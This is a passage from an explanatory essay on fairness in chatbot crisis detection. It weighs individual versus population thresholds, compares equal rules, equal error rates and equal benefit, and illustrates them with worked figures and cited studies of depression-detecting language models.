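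The paper recommends keeping the two comparisons separate and recording the circumstances of each observation. With enough data, the system can compare someone's behaviour in a noisy room with their past behaviour in noisy rooms. This makes the comparison fairer but lengthens the cold start, because each situation needs its own history. With too little data, the system should report that instead of producing a precise-looking score.

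The argument is a good reason for a chatbot not to treat flat, blunt or repetitive writing as a symptom. It would be a mistake to extend it to a suicide plan. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga don't deny that disability and impairment exist, and an absolute limit on a stated intention to die is based on the danger to the person, not on how much they differ from others. Cases between these two, such as Ana's, are harder. Whether her bleakness is her style or her illness depends on how she is living, which a chatbot usually has to ask about. The authors think a behaviour becomes clinically informative only in the light of such facts, including its consequences and how long it has lasted.

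### Equal rules, equal error rates and equal benefit

People who call a detector fair may mean that it applies the same rule to everyone, makes mistakes equally often in every group, or benefits every group equally. Achieving one of these aims may require giving up another.

Using the same rule for everyone is the easiest kind of fairness to check, but also the easiest to satisfy. "Flag anyone above 60" applies equally to everyone, and so does "flag anyone two standard deviations above their own average". Ana and Ben could each object to one of these rules and accept the other.

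Two groups usually need different rules to have the same error rates. In the example at the start of this section, raising the second group's threshold by half a standard deviation gives both groups a 2.3% false-alarm rate and 84% sensitivity. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, so the system may need to collect or guess something as sensitive as race. The higher threshold also increases the share of the second group's crises that the system misses from 7% to 16%.

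Raising the second group's threshold to equalize error rates could help or harm that group, depending on what a flag does. Among 100,000 users from the group, with 150 in crisis, the higher threshold would avoid about 4,400 false alarms and miss about 14 more crises, or roughly 320 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Under the invented weights from the first section, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded gentle reply but only twice as bad as a mistaken police visit. The higher threshold would therefore leave the group worse off if a flag only softened the chatbot's tone, but much better off if a flag sent the police.

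A fairness measure that counts only missed cases can hide a difference in false alarms. When Junias and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini three labelled examples, it caught 73% of depressed men and 71% of depressed women. Their fairness measure compares only these rates, known as sensitivity, so the model scored a nearly perfect 0.98 out of 1. But only 37% of its flags on men were correct, compared with 69% of those on women. The balanced accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 35% of men without depression and 19% of women without it.

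Even if a detector has the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate in every group, its flags are less likely to be correct in groups where crises are rarer. Making flags equally reliable across these groups would require different error rates.

A detector can also be equally bad for every group. Junias and colleagues trained an older language model with a penalty for performing unequally across racial groups. It caught about 98% or more of depressed participants in all three groups, but its balanced accuracy was only about 0.57, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 85% of participants without depression. Another method, which focused on whichever group the model performed worst on, raised balanced accuracy for Hispanic participants from 0.50 to 0.78 but lowered it for White participants from 0.75 to 0.65.

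Equal benefit comes closest to what users probably care about, but it is the hardest to measure. It depends on whether a flag leads to help the person can use, and on how much a mistake harms them. A false alarm does more harm to someone who fears the police than to someone who doesn't. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose weaker conditions that a company could test, since they require only that using personal data leaves no group worse off. Meeting them might mean using individual baselines for frequent users with stable moods and a population threshold for new users or those whose history is dangerous. Two people who wrote the same message could then get different responses, partly because of how often each had written before.
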